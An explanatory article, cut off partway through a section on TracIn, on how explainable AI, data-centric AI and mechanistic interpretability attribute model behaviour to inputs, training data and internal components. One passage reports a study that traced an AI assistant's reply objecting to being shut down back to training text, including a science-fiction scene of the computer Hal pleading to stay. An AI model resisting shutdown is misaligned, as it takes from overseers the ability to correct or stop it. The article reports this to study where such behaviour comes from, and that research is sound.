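# Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI and Mechanistic Interpretability: How Three Ways of Understanding Models Relate

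## What are explainable AI, data-centric AI and mechanistic interpretability?

Explainable AI, data-centric AI and mechanistic interpretability are three research traditions in machine learning that can help explain why a trained model behaves as it does. This behavior needs explaining because developers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, and that procedure produces a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers in explainable AI look for an explanation mainly in the input, such as the words of a question or the pixels of a photograph. Those in data-centric AI study the examples from which the model learned, and those in mechanistic interpretability study the parts inside the network and what they compute.

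The traditions developed in separate communities with different purposes. But in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the three use many of the same techniques. Zhang (2025, *Technical Deep Dive 1*) taught them together in a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

### A language model completing a sentence

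Suppose a language model has to continue the words "In 2008 American voters elected Barack". The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Obama" a probability close to 1.

The model computes the probabilities from the words using arithmetic on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. They start out random, so at first "Obama" is about as likely as any other token. Training uses text in which the next token is known. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If "Obama" had a probability of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1.

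The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly while the others stayed put. A training step moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. In practice, a step averages the loss over many passages of text, and training repeats the step many times. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can run the sentence through successive checkpoints to find out when the model began to complete it correctly.

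Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a series of additions. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this for layer ℓ as

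h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h is the residual stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and their job is to move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position it can draw on, mixes the vectors at those positions according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. A head working at "Barack" might put most of its weight on "elected", and so bring in the information that the sentence concerns an election. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "Barack" into probabilities for the next token.

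Activations are all the numbers and vectors that the parts of the network produce while processing a sentence. They differ from sentence to sentence, whereas the parameters stay the same after training.

Since the layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLP blocks contributed. We can therefore ask how much each part contributed. Elhage and colleagues point out that the path that skips every layer, from the vector for "Barack" straight to the output, often captures the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". The words "2008" and "elected" may then matter less to the prediction than a reader would guess.

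### Explainable AI

Early AI programs reasoned by logical rules and could print the chain of inferences behind a conclusion. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that these traces did not give users the understanding they needed, and that the programs were too brittle for real problems. The machine learning methods that replaced them performed much better but left no such trace. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme called explainable AI to address this problem.

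DARPA's programme was for people who must act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a recommendation, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle along a route. These users want to know why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. DARPA therefore judged explanations by their effect on people. Its eleven development teams were to test users on a task with explanations, with partial explanations and without any, and measure their satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. Another team worked on the psychology of explanation.

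Gunning and Aha list three technical strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable representations, using types of model that are readable from the start, and experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. Their example of the third is LIME, now one of the best-known ways of scoring the parts of an input, though such scoring was only one part of a much larger plan.

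The main dispute within explainable AI became whether to explain a model after the fact or build a readable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for readable models out of concern for the people affected by decisions, such as prisoners wrongly denied parole. Her central argument is about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does, rather than how convincing it sounds. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If explanations match the model nine times in ten, a user still can't tell which ones are wrong.

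Similar outputs are also weak evidence that two models work the same way. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS depends on race beyond those correlations.

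Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. DARPA had illustrated that belief with a graph of performance against explainability, which she criticises for having no data behind it and no units on its axes. Gunning and Aha themselves call the graph "notional". She cites her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset and readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data. She also reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

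This evidence is strong for tables of data whose columns have a plain meaning, and Rudin makes her claim most firmly there. It applies poorly to language models, because no short list of rules can complete arbitrary sentences. Neural networks can, however, be designed to be partly interpretable. Barez and colleagues describe sparse networks, whose training keeps most connections or activations at zero, and "concept bottleneck" models, which must pass each prediction through a set of concepts that people chose in advance. A bottleneck model loses accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. Sparse networks also lose accuracy, though making them larger can recover it. The large models already in use can only be explained after the fact, and Rudin's question about faithfulness applies to all such explanations.

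### Data-centric AI

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of Landing AI, led the campaign that popularized the name "data-centric AI". In his March 2021 letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he expressed the idea as an equation: "AI systems = Code + Data". For decades researchers had held the data fixed, using benchmark datasets, and improved the code. Ng advised many teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, to hold the code fixed and improve the data. The checks he suggested include whether the examples cover the important cases and whether different people label the same thing in the same way. For example, one transcriber might write "um, yes please" where another writes "um … yes please". He and his colleagues also ran a competition in which entrants could change only the dataset.

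The idea of data-centric AI is older than Ng's campaign. Hazy Research, a laboratory at Stanford, says its members were giving talks in about 2016 arguing that models were becoming a commodity and that training data would drive progress. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (2022) treats Ng's campaign as the culmination of earlier work on data quality.

Ng defined data-centric AI as "the discipline of systematically engineering the data used to build an AI system". The aim is a better system, and the field's tasks reflect that. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) groups them under three goals: developing training data, developing the data that a finished model receives (such as test sets and prompts), and maintaining data over time. Its table has about thirty entries, from crowdsourced labelling to query rewriting. One of them, listed under "understanding",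 is data valuation, which estimates how much each example is worth. Zhang and colleagues call tracing behaviour to training examples a core approach of data-centric AI, but it has a smaller place in Zha and colleagues' classification.

Data selection for language models is typical work in data-centric AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes *CLIMB*, an NVIDIA system that groups a large body of text into clusters by meaning, then searches for the mixture of clusters on which a small trial model reaches the lowest loss. A model with under a billion parameters trained on the resulting dataset of 400 billion tokens outperforms comparable models trained on far larger, unfiltered collections. Developers can improve a model this way without knowing why it completes any given sentence as it does.

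Cleaning, valuation and attribution are easy to confuse because they often use the same formulas. *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (2025) distinguishes them by the question each answers. Cleaning deals with noise, gaps and inconsistencies in a dataset, such as web pages that misspell Obama's name. Valuation concerns how important an example is for the model's learning, and *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) lists its uses as cleaning, choosing subsets, buying new data and deciding which examples to label next. Attribution, which Zhang and colleagues also call "valuation", concerns an example's effect on particular predictions, such as which pages made "Obama" likely after "elected Barack". Of the three, only attribution would count as explaining the model's behaviour in explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability.

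### Mechanistic interpretability

In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened a series of articles known as the Circuits thread with *Zoom In*. They wrote that most interpretability research sought simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed to examine networks as if under a microscope, studying single neurons and even single weights, for thousands of hours if necessary. Working at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image classifier, they made three claims, which they labelled speculative: networks contain understandable units, which correspond to directions in the space of activations; weights connect these units into circuits that carry out recognisable computations; and similar units and circuits form in different networks. For example, InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They also acknowledged that neurons with several unrelated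 meanings are a large obstacle, because every connection to such a neuron is hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Several of the researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and began studying language models. There, Elhage and colleagues were the first to explicitly define mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They started with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding MLP blocks.

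Reverse engineering a model's algorithm is more ambitious than scoring its components, because it requires explaining what a component computes and how the next one uses its output. Scores are at most a first step towards that explanation. Mechanistic interpretability has since expanded well beyond reverse engineering. Barez and colleagues survey work on how internal mechanisms form during training, and on monitoring a model through its activations, steering its behaviour and editing what it has learned.

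*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strict technical use, it describes research that discovers causal mechanisms between input and output at the level of the network's internal representations. The paper's example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Barack Obama" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Obama" more likely after a later "Barack" simply because of the earlier occurrence. This use excludes tests of only inputs and outputs, as well as findings that an activation merely correlates with a topic. A few researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work.

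The looser technical use of "mechanistic" covers any study of a model's internals. In a third, cultural use, the word refers to any work a particular community produces, and in a fourth it has come to mean interpretability research in general.

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the drift to the history of two communities. Olah coined the term in computer vision, where interpretability then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a prediction is sensitive to. He wanted to distinguish circuits from those maps, which were meeting growing scepticism. In language processing, however, researchers had been examining neurons, attention and internal representations since about 2016, and had held their own workshop since 2018. When the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, their aims largely continued this work, but the newcomers who followed them were often from outside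 the field. Many had joined because they feared that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and the older community complained that they were reinventing its methods. Members of that community later adopted the label, partly because students and funders were looking for it.

A paper's label is therefore poor evidence of what the paper establishes. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, return to something near the strict use. They call an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, for example by removing a component to see what changes. They write that tracing behaviour to training data is not mechanistic by this standard, because it explains the behaviour by the data rather than the model's computation. They still cover it because researchers increasingly use internal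 analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it.

### Attribution and the word "feature"

The three traditions come closest to each other in attribution, which scores how much each of several factors contributes to a model's output. Zhang and colleagues define three kinds, based on what is scored. Input attribution scores parts of the input, such as how much "2008", "elected" and "Barack" each contribute to the prediction "Obama". Data attribution scores training examples, so a news report from 2008 might rank above a recipe. Component attribution scores internal parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. All three can be applied to the same output, and a high score of one kind does not rule out a high score of another. For example, an attention head may matter because it carries information from the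 word "elected", which it may do because of news reports in the training data.

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for a part of the input, and call input attribution "feature attribution". Olah and colleagues mean a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues mean any geometric structure in that space whose activity predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In Zha and colleagues' table, "feature selection" is a way of making a dataset smaller. A paper about "attributing an output to features" could therefore be about words in the input or patterns inside a network. The terms "input feature" and "internal feature" distinguish the two. In the example, the word "elected" is an input feature, and a direction in the residual stream that tracks American politicians, if the model has one, is an internal feature.

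## How do explanation methods find which parts of an input mattered?

Suppose a language model is given "In 2008 American voters elected Barack" and predicts "Obama". To score how much each word contributed to that prediction, input attribution methods need the prediction as a single number. For language models, this number is often the logit, a token's raw score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. Below, f(x) is this number for input x.

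Occlusion, Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients are among the best-known methods. Each compares the real input with altered versions of it. They differ in which altered versions they use and how they turn the outputs into scores, and these choices can change which word scores highest.

### Occlusion

Occlusion takes away one part of the input and measures how far the output falls. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the score of token i as

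score(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Zhang and colleagues write that the method comes from computer vision, where researchers replaced patches of a picture with grey squares. It needs one extra run of the model for each part of the input and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Removing one part at a time gives misleading scores when parts work together. Suppose a model predicts a politician's name if the input contains "voters" or "elected", and the input contains both. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although removing both would change the prediction. When the output depends on both parts being present, the scores can be too high. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and let 0 stand for "absent". The output is 1, and it drops to 0 if either number is absent. Occlusion therefore gives each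 number a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the parts of the input. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. With n parts in all, the score of part i is

score(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

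where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, or how much the output changes when i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is thus the average marginal contribution of i over every order in which the parts could arrive.

In the example where the output is the smaller of two numbers, the numbers can be introduced in two orders. In either order, introducing the first number leaves the output at 0, because the other is still 0, and introducing the second raises it to 1. Each number gets an average score of ½, and the scores now add up to the output.

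The exact average is hard to compute because an input with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. The six words of the Obama sentence have 64, but twenty words have more than a million. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 runs of the model for a single ordering of its pixels. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a sample of subsets, most often with KernelSHAP, usually called SHAP. Even so, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), the computation it needs on long texts limits large-scale use.

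### LIME

LIME approximates the model near one input with a much simpler one. It makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results:

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing. LIME chooses b and the coefficients w to minimize the squared differences between g and f. Copies closer to the original count for more, and a penalty keeps the formula simple. The coefficient wᵢ is the score of part i.

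For the smaller of two numbers, there are four possible copies, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. If we weight all four equally and apply no penalty, the best fit has coefficients of ½ and b = −¼. The formula then predicts ¾ for the full input, but the true output is 1. This illustrates Rudin's objection that a simpler model must be wrong somewhere.

### Integrated Gradients

Attribution methods use the gradient of the model's output, rather than the gradient of the loss used in training. This gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each part of the input. A computer can calculate these rates for all parts at once. For a picture, the result is a saliency map.

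But a gradient describes only very small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2 and the baseline, the input that stands for "absent", is 0, then x has raised the output from 0 to 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there.

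Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. In the example, the point is at 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its integral over α is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2 − 0, gives a score of 1.

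In practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral within 5%. Users can check it, because the exact scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and Shapley values have it too. But two complete methods can still divide the total differently. For the smaller of two numbers, x₁ is the smaller one all along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit:

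| Method | Score of x₁ = 1 | Score of x₂ = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| LIME (equal weights, no penalty) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values here "somewhat subjective". They defend Integrated Gradients with axioms. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and inputs that play identical roles should get equal scores. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line satisfies all the axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms.

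The method has helped researchers find faults in networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, it showed that the word "charles" triggered the answer type "yes or no". In a chemistry network, it gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

### The choice of baseline

All these scores depend on the baseline, the input value chosen to represent absence. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is constant from the baseline to x = 2, so Integrated Gradients gives 0. With a baseline of −1, it gives 2. Both scores are correct because each measures the change in output from its own baseline.

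For pictures, the usual baseline is a black image. A black pixel then always scores zero, even if the model recognised an animal by its black fur, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each token's vector with a vector of zeros. They admit this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a natural limit.

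Madsen and colleagues are less satisfied with such baselines. If a model was not trained on blanked-out tokens, its output on them may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the missing word's contribution. One remedy is to replace the word with plausible alternatives, as ReAGent does, one of the methods that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, changed the training instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so its training already includes masks in place of missing words. This makes occlusion more meaningful, but it doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

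### Tests with randomised models

A saliency map that highlights a bird can look convincing without revealing anything about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. To destroy what image classifiers had learned, they replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

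A map that explains what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Maps from plain gradients did, as did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of a picture using a late layer of the network. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

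Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. The outline remained because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the picture shows through in the map. Someone looking only at the map's brightness could mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

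*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. It highlighted the right object in trained models and gave visibly different maps for models with random weights. The original failures are still a good reason to distrust a map's appearance, but they do not rule out a method for every task.

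### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared whether the methods agreed on the top inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but did not mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

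The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across regions, while the correlation across pixels was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

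Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the table above illustrates. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that eight of them, including occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, fit a simple model to the complex one and differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure the fit. But users seldom know which neighbourhood they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations in an online study, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

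When two columns of a table are correlated and carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. An explanation of one model may therefore fail to hold for an equally accurate replacement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no method can rank such inputs in a way that is faithful, stable and complete at once.

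### A limit on complete methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution scores from any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be useless for predicting what would happen if an input changed. People often read scores this way, for example by taking a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would raise the chance of a loan. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

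The idea is visible with one input, a baseline of 0 and x = 2. Completeness forces the score to equal f(2) − f(0). Consider three functions that are 0 at 0 and 1 at 2:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at 2
- x/2, which is rising at 2
- a function that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls in a straight line, so that it is falling at 2

All three get a score of 1, but their plain gradients are 0, ½ and −1. Unlike the score, the gradient indicates whether a slightly larger x would leave the output unchanged, raise it or lower it.

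The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose a user sees only the score and must decide between two kinds of model behaviour near x, such as rising and falling. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, the guaranteed rate of correct detections cannot exceed the rate of false alarms, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss. The proof leaves the model unchanged near x and alters it further away, towards the baseline, until the score takes any desired value.

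The worst case over all possible models may not describe the models that training produces, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one input at a time, measured the effect on the network's output, and checked whether the scores could have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat chance. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every input to its minimum than with one that set every input to zero, but users could not have learned this from the data beforehand.

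The scores correctly divide up the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but they don't measure the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the question and then, where possible, answering it by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows quickly if inputs have to change together. For the Obama sentence, a direct test could simply replace "2008" with other years and track the probability of "Obama".

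### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, the other main product of explainable AI, build such a test into the explanation. They describe a change to the input that would alter the output, usually the smallest that can be found. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the model would have approved the loan at a slightly higher income. This use is called algorithmic recourse, and it was one of the tasks on which Bilodeau and colleagues found attribution scores unreliable.

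Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation, but they can't check a score this way. A counterfactual explanation is narrower than a score, though. Several different changes may reverse the same decision, and some, such as being younger, don't help the applicant. Madsen and colleagues note that advice based on one model may also fail under another that is equally accurate.

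### Input attribution on large language models

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers or small networks, which produce one output per input. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only prompt tokens can receive scores, the credit goes to "black".

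Nguyen measured this with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, an open model, using 120 factual questions. The model's earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. The rest went to formatting tokens, which carry no content. When Nguyen held the model's words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Even explaining a token's probability instead of its logit changed the ranking of prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two rankings. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could therefore blame either the model's own wording or the source document, depending on a setting that many tools don't make explicit.

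Completeness also failed for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks. The choice of blocks changes abruptly along the line from baseline to input, and gradients do not reflect these changes. With 200 steps, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was 47% of that change. Holding the choice of blocks fixed cut the gap to 17%. The rankings were still useful. For 91% of the tokens explained, removing tokens in order of their score reduced the output faster than removing them in random order. A ranking can therefore be useful even when completeness fails, and the theorem shows that completeness does not guarantee a useful ranking.

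Comparisons with random scores are not always so favourable. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that an existing test rewarded methods for keeping more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and beat Integrated Gradients, which kept 18. Huang and Chan repeated the comparison on Llama and Mistral models with the number of words held equal. When the test kept the high-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average, but no method was clearly best, and the advantage appeared mainly when more than half the words remained. When the test removed those words, Integrated Gradients tied with random scores on one of the two models. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words badly or the models needed more context.

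Some of the difficulty comes from treating each token separately. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence from the prompt, through each sentence the model writes, to the final answer. Adding this approach to five existing methods improved their faithfulness in all 40 tests on two sets of questions, with Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion parameters.

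But part of an answer may not come from the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing the sentences attribution methods identified as important had a limited effect on what models wrote, because the models could produce plausible text from what they had learned in training.

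## How is a model's behaviour traced to its training data?

Researchers use data attribution to find out which training examples taught a model something, such as to continue "elected Barack" with "Obama".

### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct test is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the two models. If the new model gives "Obama" a lower probability, the example contributed to the original prediction. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, requires a full training run for every example, which is impractical for a large language model. Several other methods are designed to approximate its result.

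Leave-one-out retraining can miss important examples, just as occlusion can miss important words. If two copies of a news report are the only source of a fact, the model still learns the fact if only one copy is removed, so both copies score zero. Data Shapley applies Shapley values to training examples, so the two copies share the credit equally. But Zhang and colleagues point out that each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n training examples needs its own training run, so researchers use approximations.

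### The influence function

The influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining the model. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because the pulls of the different examples cancel out. Now give example z a little more weight by adding ε times its loss to the average. This adds a pull of ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters have to move by some amount δ before the pulls cancel again. For a small move, the gradient changes by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore

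Hδ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The last step is to work out how this move affects the prediction we want to explain, called the test case:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. If the sum is positive, removing z would make the prediction worse, so z was helpful.

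The gradient on the training example, ∇L(z), measures how strongly the loss on that example depends on each parameter. It is small for examples the model already predicts well and large for unusual ones. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. The Hessian measures how steeply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum, so the same gradient moves them further in directions where the loss rises slowly. The gradient on the test case, ∇L(test), measures how much that change affects the loss on this particular prediction.

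Koh and Liang used a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s to show that the Hessian is necessary. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognise a given 7, though many of those images were harmful.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its job is to estimate the mean of 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)², and the average loss is smallest at the mean, θ = 3. The gradient for z is θ − z, so the gradient for the 6 is −3. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient goes up by 1 whenever θ does. According to the formula, removing the 6 should change θ by

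(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1

This would move the estimate from 3 to 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

The prediction falls short because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset, in which the 6 still helps to hold the estimate in place. With only two of the three examples left, the Hessian drops from 1 to ⅔, so the same pull moves the estimate 1.5 times as far. For a mean of n numbers, the true movement is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, which is 50% larger with three numbers but only 0.1% with a thousand. The error is therefore negligible when we remove one example from a large dataset, but it matters when we remove a large share of the data.

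The Hessian is easy to compute here because there is only one parameter. With p parameters, a gradient has p entries and the Hessian has p², which is a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Inverting the matrix takes about p³ operations. Koh and Liang approximated H⁻¹∇L(test) without computing the full Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They only had to do this approximation once per test case, then combine the result with the gradient of each training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predictions for the 500 training examples with the largest scores closely matched the results of actual retraining.

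### Influence functions on large language models

Until 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC.

EK-FAC builds on an older approximation, K-FAC, which Barez and colleagues explain in detail. K-FAC ignores how parameters in different layers affect each other. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are independent of the gradients that flow back during training. This lets it approximate the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the activations and one for the gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while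 the two smaller ones have two million together. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate of how strongly the loss curves in each direction.

In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages only shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The top one was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence generally came from many passages, which suggests that models don't usually just repeat a few memorised texts. Surprisingly, influence fell to nearly zero when a training passage had the key phrases in the opposite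 order.

Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they found. They also considered only the parameters in MLP blocks and studied the models before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants.

### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. A training step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, and so changes the test loss by about −η∇L(test) · ∇L(z). If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the model on z also improves it on the test case. TracIn adds up these products:

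score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

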